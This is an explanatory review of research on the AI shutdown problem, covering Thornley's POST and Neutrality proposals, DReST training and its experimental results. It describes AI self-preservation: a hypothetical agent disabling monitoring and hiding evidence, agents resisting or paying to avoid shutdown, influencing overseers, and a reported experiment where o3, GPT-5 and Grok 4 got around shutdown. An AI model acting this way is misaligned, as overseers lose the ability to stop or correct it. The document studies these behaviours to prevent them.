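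However, an agent that behaves differently between attempts can still pursue a goal persistently within one of them. Suppose an agent runs the same maintenance job thirty times. It does the job properly in 29 runs, but in the other it decides that the monitoring software is an obstacle and spends six hours disabling it and hiding the evidence. Error-incoherence would be high because the bad outcome appears in only one run, even though the agent would be pursuing a harmful goal with skill and persistence during that run.

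## Can an agent be trained to be capable without complete preferences?

An agent that disables its monitoring software to avoid being switched off must prefer a longer run to a shorter one. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Training such agents also tests the coherence argument in practice. If capable agents inevitably come to maximize expected utility, an agent trained to have this gap in its preferences should either be less capable or lose the gap as it improves.

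### Why a gap might prevent resistance

An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between a shorter run and a longer one only if it is exactly indifferent. A small improvement to the longer run could then lead it to resist shutdown, and one to the shorter run could lead it to misbehave to get itself switched off. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show that, given some other plausible conditions, agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about shutdown.

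Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives up completeness and proposes a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters before it shuts down. A trading agent that satisfied POST would prefer earning $10 in a one-day run to earning $5 in a one-day run, but would have no preference between earning $5 in a one-day run and $1 million in a two-day run. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

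Thornley responds to the objection that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time. He says that agents in the real world can't choose exactly how long they will run and can only make some lengths more likely than others. He argues that a competent agent with no preference between the lengths won't give anything up to shift probability from one to another, just as someone who doesn't mind which ice cream flavour they win on a prize wheel won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin. He calls this property Neutrality.

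His example is a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips.

| Option | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip either way, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is bad. This requires that resisting leave the agent less able to pursue its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because resisting uses up time, energy or computing power.

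### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned this idea into a training method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent plays a series of episodes in the same environment, collecting coins, and earns less if it keeps choosing the same length. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

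λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest total coin value the agent could collect at that length. If the agent had spread its choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times by now. It therefore earns a bonus for choosing a length it has chosen less often than that and a penalty for one it has chosen more often.

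Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as it can, so its coins are worth 1 before the discount.

| Episode | Length chosen | N | (i − 1)/k | Reward | Reward for the other length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | Short | 0 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Long | 2 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

If the agent chooses the length of each run by tossing a fair coin, it earns a total of about 4.01 on average. Choosing the long run every time would earn only 3.70. Alternating would earn 4.11, but the agent can't do this because it can't remember earlier episodes or tell one from another. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent can maximize its expected reward over a series only by choosing every length with equal probability and collecting as much as possible at whichever length it chooses.

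### Results in a small gridworld

The researchers measured these two behaviours separately. If P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, and C is the value of the coins it collects, then

usefulness = Σₗ P(l) · E(C | l) / max E(C | l)

neutrality = −Σₗ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

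The main environment was a small grid containing coins worth 1, 2 and 3. An episode ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. At best, the agent could collect the coin worth 2 in a short episode and the coin worth 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, for 131,072 episodes each. The DReST agents scored 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, while the ordinary agents scored 0.199 and 0.936. Both groups learned to collect coins at about the same speed.

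Developers won't always know m, the most an agent could achieve at each length. When the researchers left m out of the formula, neutrality stayed above 0.5 (roughly an 89–11 split) as long as the best coin at one length was worth no more than ten times the best coin at the other.

### Larger agents and language models

These first agents stored their choices in a table and faced the same grid in training and testing. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks for 100 million steps with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written multiple-choice versions of the coin task. In an updated write-up, they trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts about ordinary work such as writing a policy memo. Each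 prompt offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long run.

| System | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agents | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C agents | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
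| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The comparison systems in the first three rows were trained on an ordinary reward. Those in the last two rows were the same models before DReST training, so these two rows don't show how DReST compares with ordinary training on the same tasks.

The neural network agents trained with DReST were more useful than the ordinary agents on new grids, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

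An agent may choose randomly because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest a gap. In 1,000 test prompts, the long option's coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the short option's, yet the model chose the short option 564 times. If it had been indifferent when the difference was 1, it should have preferred the long option when the difference was 25.

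The two larger models also took a test closer to Thornley's paperclip example. In one prompt, a model is writing a speech that will score 4 if the model shuts down early and 9 if it shuts down late, with a 60% chance of early shutdown. The model can spend time lowering that chance to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Spending the time raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score for both early and late shutdown, so a neutral agent would refuse.

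| Model | Average probability of paying, before DReST | After DReST | Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer, before DReST | After DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

Neither model had trained on prompts that involved changing the chances of shutdown, so the training generalized. But a neutral agent would never pay to change those chances, and if Qwen sampled its answers from its probabilities, it would still pay about three times in ten. When Llama-3.2-3B could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

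### Would the gap last?

Wentworth and Lorell wrote *Why Not Subagents?* partly in response to an early version of Thornley's proposal. They argue that contracts would close the gaps in an agent's preferences. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems to support the view that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies.

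A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worried that an agent might settle on a plan that ensures the button is pressed, or one that ensures it isn't, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Neutrality rules out such a plan if it leaves the agent worse off at some length and better off at no other, but not if it leaves the agent no worse off at any length.

Further training is a more immediate threat to the gap. If an agent can always tell what situation it is in, at least one of the best policies for an ordinary reward involves no random choice. Continued training on such a reward would therefore give the agent no reason to keep choosing at random, and would favour long runs wherever they earned more. The coin-collecting agents trained on an ordinary reward learned to favour long runs in this way. Developers would probably have to keep using DReST in later stages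 of training. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests adding it to the environments they already use and giving agents clear ways to stop, ask for more time or spend resources to keep running. The experiments measured neutrality after DReST training and did not test whether it survives further training on an ordinary reward.

### Would neutrality carry over to a real shutdown?

The language models answered multiple-choice questions about hypothetical shutdowns, which is very different from acting as an agent with access to its own servers. Even in this format, Llama-3.1-8B learned something broader than neutrality, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have left its score unchanged or improved it at every trajectory length. Qwen3-8B behaved more as the theory predicts. It favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at every trajectory length, and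 became nearly indifferent when the score was unaffected.

Thornley expects POST to generalize better than human values do, because it is simple and easy to reward correctly, since developers can easily observe how long a run lasts. This is plausible, but Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to satisfy POST reliably could be as hard as aligning it. They plan to compare how well POST and alternative conditions generalize.

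Thornley also discusses cases where a neutral agent might resist shutdown. For example, it could build a paperclip factory on top of its only off switch because that was the most convenient site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

In a harder case, the agent takes successful resistance as evidence of its power. It expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and survives to the second step, but only 3 if it allows shutdown and survives. Resisting is now worse at the shorter length and better at the longer one, so Neutrality doesn't determine what the agent chooses. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting. In his example, this raises its chance of surviving from 10% to only 10.01%. His reply may be too optimistic,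 since a little effort could overcome weak safeguards.

### What the agent gives up

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the usefulness measure leaves out a loss in performance, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. In the first gridworld, an agent that always pressed the button and collected the best coin would average 3 per episode. An ideal DReST agent would press it half the time and average 2.5, although both would have a usefulness of 1. The loss has no upper limit, because a DReST agent would still choose the short run half the time even if the long one offered a thousand coins.

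Thornley and colleagues chose the measure deliberately, since scoring agents on total coins would reward a preference for longer runs. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense because they can invest. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account immediately, or add nothing now and $3 if it is still running at the next step. Neutrality alone doesn't settle this choice, so he derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from further assumptions. It requires the agent to choose option X over option Y whenever

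Σₗ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σₗ uₗ(Yₗ)

where Xₗ is what X leads to if the run has length l, and uₗ is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. If each dollar is worth one unit at either length, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

An expected-utility maximizer would multiply each length's term by the probability of that length given its choice, but this agent leaves those probabilities out. With the same utilities, it would therefore invest even if it had a 99% chance of shutting down before the money arrived. Developers could limit such mistakes by training the agent to give more weight to the lengths they consider likely.

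They couldn't remove the drawback entirely, because the agent is supposed to ignore the benefit of making a longer run more likely. Suppose its rented server will probably switch off on Friday, and a $10 renewal would give it time to finish a $1,000 job. The renewal makes a longer run more likely but leaves the agent $10 poorer at every run length, so a neutral agent won't pay. Its owner could pay instead, which is inconvenient but leaves a person in control of how long the agent runs.

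### Agents trained on ordinary rewards

The experiments show that training can give an agent a preferential gap while leaving it good at simple tasks. This counts against the claim that capability always removes such gaps, although none of the tasks was long or difficult. The agents also depart from expected-utility theory less than their incomplete preferences suggest. Thornley expects that in deployment, where every option leaves some chance of each possible length of time before shutdown, they will have complete preferences and behave like expected-utility maximizers that are certain they can't affect when they shut down. Under the proposal, maximizing expected utility would therefore no longer lead an agent to resist shutdown.

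The results are much less informative about what happens without DReST. Ordinary training gave the coin-collecting agents a firm preference about length, but longer runs in their environments usually yielded more coins. If length did not affect the score, ordinary training would not reward agents for having such a preference or for lacking one. The agents may also have had preferential gaps between outcomes that the researchers never compared.

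An agent with complete preferences might still allow shutdown. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing could do harm, so an agent that cared about people's wishes might comply. He also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and kept working 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt also explained how to carry out the shutdown. These models were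 working on an assigned task and mostly allowed shutdown once the instructions were clear, whereas Thornley designed his method for agents whose goals would lead them to ignore such instructions.
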